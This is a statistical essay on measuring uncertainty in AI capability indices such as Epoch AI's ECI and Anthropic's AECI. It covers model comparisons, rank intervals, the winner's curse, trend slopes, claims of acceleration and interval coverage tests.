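Epoch AI's raw scale, on which difficulties add up to zero and slopes multiply to 1, spreads the error in the origin and unit over all the benchmarks. But the origin moves whenever the list of benchmarks changes. If Epoch AI added a benchmark 21 points harder than the average of the other 41, the origin would rise by half a point and every capability would fall by the same amount.

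Ho and colleagues fixed a single benchmark, WinoGrande, instead. That origin doesn't depend on the rest of the list, but the unit depends on WinoGrande's estimated slope. If they overestimated that slope by 10% relative to the others, all distances from WinoGrande's difficulty would be 10% too large, and GPT-5's score of 2.65 should have been 2.41. Strong models don't help estimate this slope because they have saturated WinoGrande.

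Epoch AI could also keep the current scale and define each fixed point as the average of several well-measured models. With five models at each end and independent errors, the standard error of each fixed point would fall by more than half. A stronger upper reference would reduce extrapolation. *Epoch Capabilities Index* allows for new reference points in the future. If GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5 as a reference, Astra's score would lose its interval and GPT-5's would gain one, even with no new data.

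The choice of convention doesn't change the order of the models in a draw as long as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because each convention shifts and stretches all the capabilities in the draw together. Probabilities that one model is more capable than another, and intervals for ranks, are therefore the same on every version of the scale.

### Why overlapping intervals do not mean a tie

Two models' intervals can overlap even when there is strong evidence that their scores differ, so checking for overlap, as readers often do, is too strict a test for a difference. Suppose two scores have independent errors with the same standard error s. Their 90% intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are 3.29s apart. The standard error of the difference is √2·s, or 1.41s, so at that point the difference is 2.33 standard errors from zero and the higher-scoring model has a 99% probability of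 being better.

In Epoch AI's September data, GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 (156.4 to 161.5) and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 155.9 (154.1 to 157.7). The intervals overlap by more than a point. If the errors are roughly normal and independent, GPT-5.5 still has a 93% probability of being more capable. If the errors had a correlation of 0.6, the probability would be 99%.

Shorter bars lead to the opposite mistake. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* objects that some AI labs draw bars of one standard error each way, about half as long as a 95% interval. These bars can make two models look clearly different when they aren't, because they stop overlapping at a probability of 92%. The 95% intervals it recommends solve that problem but make the overlap test even stricter, since the bars for independent scores separate only when the probability reaches 99.7%. For two independent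 scores with equal standard errors, bars of 1.16 standard errors each way would stop overlapping exactly when a 90% interval for the difference excludes zero.

### The probability that one model is better

The share of posterior draws in which model A has a higher capability than model B directly estimates the probability that A is more capable. Both values have to come from the same draw, because combining separate draws would lose the errors that the two models' estimates share. With the equivalent of 400 independent draws, the minimum Epoch AI aims for, an estimated probability of 72% has a random error of about 2 percentage points.

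Bogaart and colleagues write that Epoch AI's old method did not allow this kind of comparison. It could not produce a posterior probability, but its 500 bootstrap refits could have provided a close substitute. An analyst would calculate the share of refits in which A scored higher than the other model. This share approximates the posterior probability if the priors have little influence and the refits scatter evenly around the original estimate.

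If the errors are normal, the probability has a simple formula:

P(A better than B) = Φ(d/√(s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ·s_A·s_B))

Here d is the difference in scores, s_A and s_B are the standard errors, ρ is the correlation between the errors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra had an ECI score of 166 in September 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. The table uses these published scores with an illustrative standard error of 2 for each.

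| Correlation between the errors | Standard error of the difference | Probability that Astra is more capable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 76% |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 87% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 99% |

All four rows are consistent with the same two intervals, so a reader who sees only the intervals can't tell which row applies.

Bogaart and colleagues' figures suggest that the errors in the two models' scores are highly correlated. In November they put the probability that Astra was more capable than Fable 5.1 at 99%. Astra's score at the time was 169. Fable 5.1 had scored 166 in October, according to Mantell and Stewart's October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, so the gap was probably about 3 points. With that gap, a probability of 99% implies a standard error of about 1.3 for the difference. If the scores had independent standard errors of 2 points each, the standard error of the difference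 would be 2.8 and the probability only 86%. Either the errors have a correlation of around 0.8, or the new Bayesian method gives these models standard errors well below 2.

The 99% may also be too high. Lee reports that Astra scores 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, a record at the time, but only 164 on its software engineering index, where Fable 5.1 has 167. A list with more mathematics benchmarks would raise Astra's score and lower Fable 5.1's. These opposite shifts reduce the correlation under the "new benchmarks" reading. Epoch AI's Bayesian model treats deviations on different benchmarks as independent, so several mathematics benchmarks count as separate evidence for Astra even if they all reflect the same strength.

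A different index can also give a different result. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, combines its own selection of tests, and its *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* gives both models a score of 53. Epoch AI's 99% probability refers to the capability that its own benchmarks measure.

A model can have a high probability of being better even if its lead is small. With a correlation of 0.6, Astra in the September example has an 87% probability of being ahead, but only a 71% probability of being ahead by more than 1 point and a 5% probability of being ahead by more than 5. The two models have a 24% probability of being within 1 point of each other. This kind of probability is the best way to report a near-tie, because a continuous posterior gives an exact tie a probability of zero.

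### Error bars made for comparisons

An index with 200 models has 19,900 pairs, too many to print. In 2004 David Firth and Renée de Menezes proposed a more compact solution called *quasi-variances*. Each model i gets a number q_i, chosen so that for every pair

q_i + q_j ≈ variance of (C_i − C_j)

The square root of a model's quasi-variance, q_i, serves as its error bar, and a reader can combine any two bars as if the errors were independent. In the example with standard errors of 2 and a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the difference is 3.2, so each model gets a quasi-variance of 1.6 and an error bar of 1.26 points. Combining the two bars gives √(1.6 + 1.6) = 1.8, the correct standard error of the difference.

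Quasi-variances handle an arbitrary origin well, because a shared shift cancels in every difference. On the ECI, the unit is uncertain too, which adds an error that grows with the distance between two models. In the first table's example, GPT-6 Astra would need a quasi-variance of about 1.0 for comparisons with Fable 5.1 but 4.9 for comparisons with GPT-5, so no single value works for both. Epoch AI could avoid most of this problem by calculating quasi-variances only for models in a narrow range, such as the current frontier, or by using the raw scale.

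### Why the top score tends to be too high

The highest of several scores tends to be too high, even if each score is right on average, because a model usually reaches first place through both real capability and favourable errors. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

The effect is largest when many models are close together. If several models are equally capable and each score has a standard error of 2, the highest score will on average be too high by:

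| Number of equally capable models | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |

Correlation reduces the effect because a shared error raises or lowers all the scores and so doesn't help any model to win.

The top-ranked model's score is overestimated less when its lead is clear. If one of two models is truly 2 points better, the one that ranks first is overestimated by 0.9 points when the errors are independent and by 0.4 points when they have a correlation of 0.6. With a true lead of 5 points, about the lead that Claude Fable 5.2 had over Astra in November, the overestimate is at most 0.2 points. It was probably larger in October, when Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra shared first place on the ECI and two other models tied at 166.

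Epoch AI's Bayesian method doesn't remove this bias, because its flat prior doesn't lower high scores. A prior based on a realistic population of models would correct the top score by about the right amount on average, but it would also lower the score of a model that really was much more capable than earlier ones.

Another approach is to correct for the selection directly, using methods that Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey developed in *Inference on Winners* (2019). One method estimates the leader's true capability as the value that would make its observed score typical among the cases in which that model comes first. For scores of 166 and 164 with independent standard errors of 2, this lowers the leader's estimate to about 165.4. If the runner-up had scored 165.5, the estimate would fall to about 161. Such a large correction isn't very believable, and the paper also gives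 a hybrid method that limits it.

### Intervals for ranks

Ranks are even less certain than scores when models are close together, because a small change in one score can move a model several places. Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter warned about this in a 1996 article on league tables of schools and hospitals, and recommended showing the uncertainty in each rank. An analyst with posterior draws can calculate this uncertainty by ranking all the models in each draw and taking the 5th and 95th percentiles of each model's rank.

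A model's average rank is 1 plus the sum of every other model's probability of being better. In Epoch AI's September data, Claude Fable 5 ranked first with a score of 162.5, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7), Claude Opus 5 (161.6) and GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1). But if the errors are independent and normal, Fable 5's average rank is about 2.3.

Rank intervals from posterior draws or bootstrap refits can exclude a model's true rank when models are tied or nearly tied. Suppose ten models have exactly the same capability, so all ten are tied for first. Draws almost never contain exact ties, and the model that scored lowest by chance will rank near the bottom in most of them. Its interval may run from sixth to tenth, even though its true rank is first.

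Magne Mogstad, Joseph Romano, Azeem Shaikh and Daniel Wilhelm (2024) avoid this by working with differences instead of simulated ranks. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026), which uses their method to rank societies, describes the steps. Applied to AI models, they are:

1. Calculate confidence intervals for the differences between a model and all the others, wide enough that all of them contain the true differences in 90% of repetitions.
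2. Count the models that are clearly better and the models that are clearly worse, meaning that the interval for the difference excludes zero.
3. If a of J models are clearly better and b are clearly worse, the rank can be anything from a + 1 to J − b.

Ranking Fable 5 among the ten highest-scoring models in the September data means comparing it with nine others, and a simple (Bonferroni) correction for nine comparisons requires a difference of at least 2.54 standard errors. If the models' errors are independent, none of the nine differences is that large, so Fable 5 could rank anywhere from first to tenth. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, its leads over Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.7 Flash are large enough, so it could rank anywhere from first to seventh. Mogstad and colleagues set the threshold with a bootstrap that accounts for overlap among the comparisons, which would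 give somewhat narrower ranges.

The threshold also depends on how many models the reader wants to judge. In *csranks*, a software package for these methods, Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) distinguish marginal from simultaneous confidence sets. A marginal set contains the true rank of one model chosen in advance 90% of the time, while simultaneous sets contain the true ranks of all the models in the table 90% of the time, so they suit a published leaderboard. Ten models make 45 pairs, which raises the simple threshold to 3.06 standard errors. With a correlation of 0.6, this extends Fable 5's range to eighth place.

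Chetverikov and colleagues also discuss sets of the models that might be among the best few. For first place, the set lists every model that might be the best. This may be the most useful format for the frontier, because most readers of a leaderboard want to know which model is best, and the set doesn't require a rank for every model.

### Does the ranking rule matter?

The results above rank models by estimated capability, but there are many other ways to rank them. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, compared 72 ranking methods, including item response models, voting rules and methods from sports rankings. They ran 20 reasoning models 80 times on each question from four 30-question mathematics competitions. For their reference ranking, they ranked the models by average accuracy over all 80 runs.

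Agreement here is Kendall's τ_b, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With 20 models and no ties, a value of 0.94 means that about 6 of the 190 pairs are in the opposite order. When every method used all 80 runs, average agreement ranged from 0.93 to 0.95 across the four competitions, and 19 to 34 methods reproduced the reference order exactly on each. A few methods agreed much less with the reference, mainly unusual voting rules and methods that gave extra weight to hard questions. The lowest value on each competition was between 0.68 and 0.79.

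The number of runs mattered more than the choice among reasonable rules. With one run per question, the best method's agreement ranged from 0.78 to 0.86, depending on the competition. With all 120 questions pooled, 21 methods tied for the best agreement at 0.865, or about 13 pairs in the wrong order.

Hariri and colleagues found that adding one run with greedy decoding, in which a model always chooses the most probable next word or word fragment, made rankings more stable but not always more accurate. The extra run reduced the random variation in agreement by 16% to 52%. It improved average agreement on three competitions but lowered it on the hardest. On the pooled questions, agreement fell to 0.786 because some models rank differently under greedy decoding.

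Another option is to rank models by the lower end of their intervals, which favours models whose performance is well established. Combined with a Rasch model, this gave the most repeatable rankings on three of the four competitions. A ranking is repeatable if one run gives nearly the same order as 80 runs under the same rule. A repeatable ranking can still be inaccurate. For example, Nanson's method, a voting rule, was the most repeatable on the pooled questions, at 0.892, but its agreement with the reference ranking was only 0.807.

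Ranking models on a linked scale by the lower end of their intervals would penalise those with few or inconsistent scores. In Epoch AI's September data, MiniMax-M2.5 scored 146.8, with an interval from 140.2 to 147.9. It would drop below Claude Opus 4, which scored 143.0 but has a lower end of 140.9. Ranking this way may suit a buyer who wants a reliable minimum, but it is a poor way to estimate which model is more capable.

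Hariri and colleagues' agreement figures reflect only randomness between runs, because the reference ranking uses the same questions as the rankings they test. Every model also answered every question. Most scores in the ECI's table are missing, so the choice of rule could matter more there. Running each benchmark 80 times would not resolve uncertainty about an order that depends on which benchmarks are included.

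## Uncertainty in trend slopes and in claims of acceleration

Researchers usually measure the pace of AI progress by estimating each model's capability, then fitting a straight line to the frontier models' scores by release date. The slope of this line, called the trend slope, is measured in points per year. Regression software calculates the trend slope's standard error from how far the scores scatter around the line. This calculation assumes that the scores' errors are independent, but scores on a linked scale share many of their errors.

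### What the regression's standard error leaves out

Suppose five models are released at the start of a year and five at the end, and their scores have independent errors with a standard error of 2 points each. The trend slope is the difference between the two group averages, and its standard error is √(4/5 + 4/5) = 1.3 points per year. The standard error estimated by a regression will be about right, because it is calculated from the scatter of scores around the line, and independent errors add to that scatter.

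If the five later models also share an error with a standard deviation of 2, perhaps because they took the same new benchmarks and the fit misestimated the difficulty of those benchmarks, the true standard error rises to √(4/5 + 4/5 + 4) = 2.4. The shared error shifts all five scores equally, so the fitted line shifts with them and the scatter around it stays the same. The reported standard error is therefore still about 1.3, and the nominal 90% interval contains the true trend slope only about 65% of the time. With 50 models in each group, the reported standard error would fall to 0.4 while the true one stayed at 2.0, and coverage would drop to about 25%.

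Such errors are likely. Ho and colleagues suspect that the newest benchmarks are easier than the fit implies. If so, the newest models' scores are all too high and the estimated trend slope is too steep.

The reference models add another shared error on the ECI, because the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 sets the unit. The rough standard errors estimated earlier for those two models, 1.3 and 0.6 points, give the 20-point gap a standard error of 1.4 points, or 7%. This adds the same 7% error to every trend slope on the scale, which is 1 point per year for a slope of 14 points per year.

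The 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's September 2026 data are consistent with this. Their scores scatter around their trend line by about 1.2 points, but their 90% intervals imply a typical standard error of about 1.4. Independent errors of that size should produce scatter of at least about 1.4 points, even if true capabilities rose in a straight line. With 13 models, the difference could be due to chance, but shared errors would also explain it. In a regression on these models, the trend slope has a standard error of 0.6 points per year, and including the reference models' error roughly doubles it.

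It is also uncertain which models were on the frontier. Claude 3 Opus counts as a record-setter because it scored 126.5 to GPT-4's 126.2, but both intervals are more than 6 points wide. Record-setters' scores also tend to be too high, and this winner's curse steepens the trend if competition at the top increases over time. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, no other model in the data scored within 4 points of it until January 2024. By September 2026, three models were within 1.5 points of the leader. If the frontier went from one model with no close rival to five equally capable models over two years, and their scores had independent errors with a standard error of 2, the top score would become 2.3 points too high on average, adding 1.2 points per year to the trend slope.

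### Recomputing the frontier in every draw

The remedy is to carry the errors through both steps:

1. Take one posterior draw or bootstrap refit, which gives every model a capability.
2. Go through the models by release date and keep those that beat all earlier ones in that draw.
3. Fit the line and store its trend slope.
4. Repeat for every draw, and take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the stored trend slopes.

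When a draw makes a new benchmark easier than the best estimate, it lowers the scores of all the models that did well on that benchmark, so the shared error affects the trend slope. In the example with five models in each group, the spread across draws would be 2.4, which is the correct value.

The four-axis index described earlier uses this approach for forecasting. For each posterior draw, it traces a *record envelope*, the highest ability that any model had reached by each date. It then extends this at the rate measured over an 18-month window and finds the date when the envelope reaches a given level, such as that of human experts. The spread of those dates across draws is the uncertainty of the forecast.

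They also include only models whose ability on the axis is well estimated, apart from some hand-picked frontier releases. Without this filter, a poorly measured model can set a false record. For example, Qwen3-Max came out in September 2025, when the ECI record was 150. In 5% of Epoch AI's bootstrap refits, it scored about 157.8 or more. If the other models kept their usual scores in such a refit, Qwen3-Max would hold the record for more than five months, and four models would drop off the frontier.

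Recomputing the frontier in each posterior draw makes the winner's curse somewhat worse, because the draw adds variation to the error already in the scores. For two equally capable models with independent standard errors of 2, the higher published score is too high by 1.1 points on average, and the higher value in a posterior draw is too high by 1.6. An analyst can avoid most of this bias by choosing models without looking at their scores, for instance by using each major developer's numbered releases.

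The spread across draws reflects errors in the scores of existing models, but not the role of chance in which models developers released and when. Readers who want to know the underlying pace of progress, rather than the trend among these particular models, need an estimate that includes both. Epoch AI includes both in its forecasts. For each of 500 bootstrap refits, it fits a trend line and uses the scatter around the line to derive a distribution for the next frontier model's score. It then pools the 500 distributions.

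Pooling this way partly double-counts independent errors, because they are already in the original scores and enter again through the refits. In the example with independent errors only, pooling would give the trend slope a standard error of 2.2 instead of 1.3. Epoch AI bases its intervals for the trend slopes themselves only on the percentiles across refits, which avoids the double counting but omits the element of chance in releases.

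The forecast for 12 November 2026 was 168.0, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2's record of 174, reported that month, is almost exactly at the upper end, although Epoch AI had changed its fitting method in the meantime.

### Putting the trend inside the model

A Bayesian analyst could instead estimate the trend together with everything else, using latent regression on release dates. This replaces the flat prior on each capability with

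C_m ~ Normal(a + b·t_m, τ²)

where t_m is the model's release date, b is the trend slope and τ is how far true capabilities typically lie from the line. The posterior for b then includes the shared errors, and the fit separates real scatter from measurement error, so it counts neither twice.

However, a straight-line prior pulls every capability estimate towards the line, with the same weighting as in partial pooling, except that s is now the standard error from a model's own scores. With τ = 2, a model whose scores put it 8 points above the trend would end up 6.4 points above it if s is 1, but only 2.5 if s is 3. New frontier models usually have the largest standard errors, so the prior would shrink the estimate of a real jump in capability most when the jump is newest, which is when people most want to detect it.

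The line would also describe all models rather than the frontier, so the release of many small, cheap models could flatten it. And the analyst has to choose the line's shape in advance, although the shape is often what is in dispute.

The four-axis index's assumption about model families is a milder version of this, in which the expected gain from one release to the next grows with the time between them. One of the index's axes is defined by older question-answering benchmarks, which nobody had run on recent frontier models. Those models' positions on that axis came from the assumption, not from data, so the researchers left it out of their forecasts.

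A sensible compromise is to estimate the published scores without using dates, as Epoch AI does, and to check the trend slope by fitting a second model that includes a time trend.

### Published trend slopes

Ho and colleagues published the first trend slopes on this kind of scale, and Epoch AI later ran a separate analysis on the ECI. The intervals in the two analyses come from different procedures.

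| Estimate | Trend slope per year | Interval | How the interval was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, models from 2023 on | 0.55 units | 0.45 to 0.67 (95%) | Not stated |
| The same, on random subsets of benchmarks | 0.54 units | 0.43 to 0.64 (95%) | 100 refits, each leaving out some benchmarks |
| The same, with earlier models added | 0.42 units | 0.37 to 0.46 (95%) | Not stated |
| Epoch AI, before April 2024 | 8.3 points | 6 to 11 (90%) | Resampled models, with a new frontier each time |
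| Epoch AI, after April 2024 | 15.5 points | 13 to 18 (90%) | The same |

Ho and colleagues' scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so one of their units is about 24 ECI points. Their two slope estimates, 0.55 and 0.42 units per year, are therefore about 13 and 10 ECI points per year. The estimates share much of their data, but their intervals barely overlap. Changing where the series starts shifts the slope by about as much as the stated uncertainty, and neither interval accounts for that choice.

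The refits on random subsets come closest to estimating how the result would change with other benchmarks, but the width of their interval depends on how many benchmarks each refit keeps. If each keeps a share k, the spread across refits is about √((1 − k)/k) times the standard error for a new list of benchmarks. Keeping half of the benchmarks therefore gives about the right width, while keeping 80% makes the interval about half as wide as it should be. Ho and colleagues do not state the share they kept, so their range of 0.43 to 0.64 shows that no small group of benchmarks drives the result, but it can't be read as a 95% confidence interval.

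The range of 6 to 11 points per year is probably too narrow. Epoch AI's intervals account for variation in which models are included but hold every score fixed, so they leave out errors in the scores, including errors shared across models. In the data for this analysis, the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 114.6 to 132.7. Epoch AI also warned that ECI estimates from before 2023, which help determine the earlier trend slope, are highly uncertain.

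### The cost of searching for a breakpoint

Epoch AI estimated its two trend slopes by searching for the date when progress sped up, using 17 frontier models released between December 2021 and December 2025. For each of 5,000 candidate dates, it fitted two straight lines that meet at that date. The fit with the smallest squared errors put the change at 8 April 2024. The later slope is 1.85 times the earlier one, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1.

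Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared the fits using AIC and BIC, on which lower values are better. AIC was 43.6 for two lines and 48.8 for one, and BIC was 47.0 and 50.4. Both measures penalize the breakpoint as an ordinary parameter, but it adds more flexibility than an ordinary parameter does. If progress was steady, there is no true breakpoint, and the search will pick the date where chance produces the largest change in slope.

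The AIC values imply that a single line leaves 1.7 times as much squared error as two lines. If Epoch AI had chosen 8 April 2024 as the date of the bend in advance, steady progress would have produced a bend that large with a probability of about 0.7%. An approximation that Robert Davies published in 1987 corrects for searching for the date and raises this probability to between 3% and 4%. By the same calculation, AIC would favour a bend in up to 30% of straight trends with 17 points, and BIC would do so in about 15%. These figures assume independent errors, and shared errors would raise them. The evidence for an acceleration is still fairly good, but much weaker than it looks without the correction.

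Epoch AI also resampled the frontier models 2,000 times and found that a two-line fit had the better AIC in 90% of the resamples and the better BIC in about 80%. These percentages are not the probability that progress accelerated, because the resamples all come from data that already contain the bend, whether or not it arose by chance.

The date of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so it ends before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI nevertheless links the acceleration to reasoning models. The requirement that the two trend lines meet may explain the mismatch. If capability jumped suddenly in September 2024, two connected lines could approximate the jump only by starting to rise faster before it.

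Ho and colleagues tested how often a search like this raises a false alarm. They simulated models and benchmarks with known trends, gave each model a random quarter of the benchmarks, ran the joint fit and searched for a breakpoint. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one passed a threshold. With moderate noise, they detected a true doubling of the pace within two to three months. When they simulated steady progress, they falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the period observed.

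A detection is weak evidence of acceleration at that rate. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a detection would raise a 50% prior probability only to 72%, and a 10% prior to 23%. The simulations may also make the method look more reliable than it is, since they assign benchmarks without regard to a model's age and include no error shared by all newer models. On real data, the method estimated a breakpoint in April 2024 and a ratio of 1.95, just under the threshold of 2.

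### Testing trend shapes on later models

Another way to compare trends is to test how well they predict the scores of AI models that were not used to fit them. This penalises overly flexible curves without any formula for complexity, because a curve that fits past noise predicts badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight shapes this way, including a single straight line, two connected lines, several smooth accelerating curves, and separate straight lines for reasoning models and all others. It fitted each shape to the data up to a cutoff, tested it on the following six months, and then refitted it with one more model.

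The comparison covered four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. On the first three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions, with reasoning models starting higher and improving roughly two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. This may be because models tested on WeirdML get no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to reveal much of a change.

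The result held when Epoch AI replaced record-setting models with the numbered releases of three major developers, a list that doesn't depend on scores and so largely avoids the winner's curse. The result also held when the frontier was measured daily, which prevents a faster pace of releases from looking like faster progress.

The test is less independent than it sounds, for three reasons. The ECI scores for 2024 came from a joint fit that already included benchmarks and models from 2025 and 2026, so the early "predictions" used some later information. Analysts also thought of splitting the data at reasoning models after seeing that progress had sped up. The three measures that agree all lean towards mathematics and programming, and the ECI and the mathematics index share some mathematics benchmarks. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the split, and Epoch AI concludes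 that the data can't determine a precise growth rate.

### How much depends on GPT-4

Epoch AI updated the split in September 2026. Its published trend lines rise by 14.2 points per year for reasoning models and 6.4 for others, a ratio of 2.2. The non-reasoning line is based on ten models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

GPT-4 has an unusually large influence on the fitted line. Epoch AI starts the line with GPT-4 because it considers it the first true frontier model in the data, and the next model on the line came out almost a year later. Refitting the line to the other nine models gives a slope of 10.8 points per year and reduces the ratio from 2.2 to 1.3.

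GPT-4's capability score is also poorly measured, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. If the other nine scores stay fixed, moving GPT-4 from the bottom of its interval to the top lowers the trend slope for non-reasoning models from 8.8 to 4.7 points per year. A claim that the pace more than doubled therefore depends heavily on this one score. Removing GPT-4 from the fit would not be justified, though, because the slow progress of 2023 may have been real.

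It is safer to say that reasoning models started from a higher level. The two trend lines are 4.7 points apart in mid-September 2024, and the scores of several models of each kind from the following months support that gap.

### Anthropic's internal index

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic introduced a trend measurement on its own version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks link the internal scores to the public ones, so AECI scores are not comparable with ECI scores.

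Anthropic fitted trends to the frontier of its own models, using each model's best-scoring configuration. For each of the three models before Mythos Preview, it fitted two lines with a breakpoint at that model and divided the later trend slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party summary of the system card, lists the trend slopes used to compute these ratios. The last column below is a rough calculation that holds the line fixed at the breakpoint and uses public release dates.

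| Breakpoint | Earlier trend slope | Later trend slope | Ratio | Change in later trend slope per 1-point error in Mythos Preview's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 6.0 |

The highest ratio, from the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, is the least reliable. Its later line covers only two months and has one model after the breakpoint, so any error in that model's score is multiplied by six. If Mythos Preview's score were 3 points lower, the three ratios would fall to about 1.7, 1.5 and 3.1.

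An error of that size is plausible. Anthropic notes that most of its benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview and that few can precisely measure a model at its level. The error bars in the system card are 95% ranges over 100 refits, each using a random 80% of the benchmarks. The formula for subsets implies that these bars are only about half as wide as they should be to reflect how much the results would vary with a new list of benchmarks. Anthropic describes the bars as quite large for Mythos Preview and names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

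Anthropic ran a check that deserves wider use. For each past release date, it repeated the whole joint fit with only the data available at that time, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. This can reveal a bias that a regression or bootstrap on today's data cannot, because later benchmarks may since have corrected the early scores. The system card does not give numerical results.

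Measuring a bend in the trend accurately does not establish its cause. Anthropic examined whether AI was already doubling the pace of its research and concluded, based partly on interviews with its human researchers, that their advances had caused the bend. It also cautioned that the faster trend might not continue. The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about 1 point above the earlier trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. Because Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, it was not part of the frontier and could not reduce the ratio. The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 still included a section on the AECI trajectory.

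### Ratios of trend slopes on a stretched scale

The ratio of two trend slopes, unlike the slopes themselves, does not depend on the scale's origin or unit, because changing either multiplies both slopes by the same number. The AECI's ratios can therefore be compared with the ECI's even though the scores cannot, and errors in the two reference models cancel in the ratio.

A ratio does change if the new scale is a curved function of the old one. Suppose the frontier rises from 125 to 133 in one year and to 148 in the next. The last row starts METR's time horizon at 10 minutes and uses the rule of thumb that it doubles with every 5 ECI points.

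| Scale | Gain in the first year | Gain in the second year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability C | 8 | 15 | 1.9 |
| 2C + 10 | 16 | 30 | 1.9 |
| ln(C − 115) | 0.59 | 0.61 | 1.0 |
| Time horizon in minutes | 20 | 212 | 10 |

All four scales rank the models identically, yet progress is steady on one and accelerates sharply on another. A claim that AI progress has doubled in speed therefore assumes that a one-point gain near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a one-point gain near the bottom.

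Points on the scale are equal in size because of the logistic curve, which defines a capability difference as the change in a score's log-odds divided by the benchmark's slope. This convention is reasonable, but the data support it only weakly, since the cut-off straight line mentioned earlier predicts scores about as well. Keeping the unit the same across old and new benchmarks also depends on the models tested on both. If the fit underestimated the slopes of the newer benchmarks by 20%, it would stretch capability differences at the top of the scale by 25%, and steady progress would appear to speed up by a factor of 1.25.

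Agreement with a scale built in another way is therefore more informative than a narrower interval on the same scale. METR's time horizon is measured in human working time, which has a meaning outside the statistics, and researchers usually study how fast the horizon doubles. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration on that measure, in October 2024. Ho and colleagues cite METR's finding that the doubling time fell from seven months to four in 2024, an acceleration of 1.75 times. Both results support a faster pace since 2024, though both accelerations are smaller than the 1.85 and 1.95 times found on the linked scales.

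## Testing whether the intervals are the right width

A 90% interval is the right width if intervals made the same way contain the true value in 90% of cases. This share is called coverage. Nobody can observe a model's true capability, so every test of coverage needs a substitute for it. An analyst can simulate models with chosen capabilities, hide some benchmark scores and predict them, or wait for better estimates of the same models.

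### Simulated score tables

The most direct test uses simulated scores. The analyst chooses a capability for every model and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark, then simulates scores for the model-benchmark pairs that have scores in the real table. The analyst runs the whole fitting procedure on each simulated table and counts how often the intervals contain the chosen capabilities. With 200 simulated tables, the standard error of one model's coverage is about 2 percentage points. Averaging over all the models in a table reduces this error less than it would if their errors were independent, because an error in a reference model shifts many scores at once. The average can also be close to the intended level when coverage is 98% for older models and 75% for new ones, so it is better to report coverage separately by capability and number of scores.

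This test would reveal a penalty that shrinks frontier scores, or percentile intervals that are too narrow for models with four scores. It would not reveal errors that the analyst did not simulate. The result also depends heavily on the noise assumed. In Ho and colleagues' simulations of accelerating progress, detection took 4.1 times as long on average when the noise increased from half the baseline level to four times that level.

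The most important assumption behind capability intervals is probably that a model's deviations on different benchmarks are independent. If n equally informative deviations have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the true standard error is √(1 + (n − 1)ρ) times the calculated one. The table shows the actual coverage of a nominal 90% interval.

| Correlation between deviations | 4 benchmarks | 10 benchmarks | 40 benchmarks |
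|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 77% | 54% |
| 0.3 | 77% | 61% | 36% |

Coverage falls as benchmarks are added, because the calculated interval shrinks while the shared part of the error stays the same. A simulation with independent noise would show 90% coverage however many benchmarks were added.

*Simulation-based calibration* is a related test for Bayesian models. The analyst draws parameters from the priors, simulates a table of scores from them, fits the model and records where each true value ranks among, say, 99 posterior draws. Over many repetitions, every rank should be equally common. If the true values often rank near the top or bottom, the posteriors are too narrow. If they cluster in the middle, the posteriors are too wide. The simulated data follow the model exactly, so uneven ranks suggest a coding error, a sampler that misses part of the posterior, or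 a shortcut in the fit. The test could expose the clipping problem that Tim H raised, since the fit would clip many of the simulated scores.

The ECI's flat priors make this test awkward. Under them, only about 4% of model-benchmark pairs would have an expected score between 10% and 90%, so most simulated tables would not resemble the real one. To avoid this, an analyst could use narrower priors in both the simulation and the fit. The checks that Epoch AI lists for every fit cover only whether the sampler has converged. They don't include simulation-based calibration or a coverage test.

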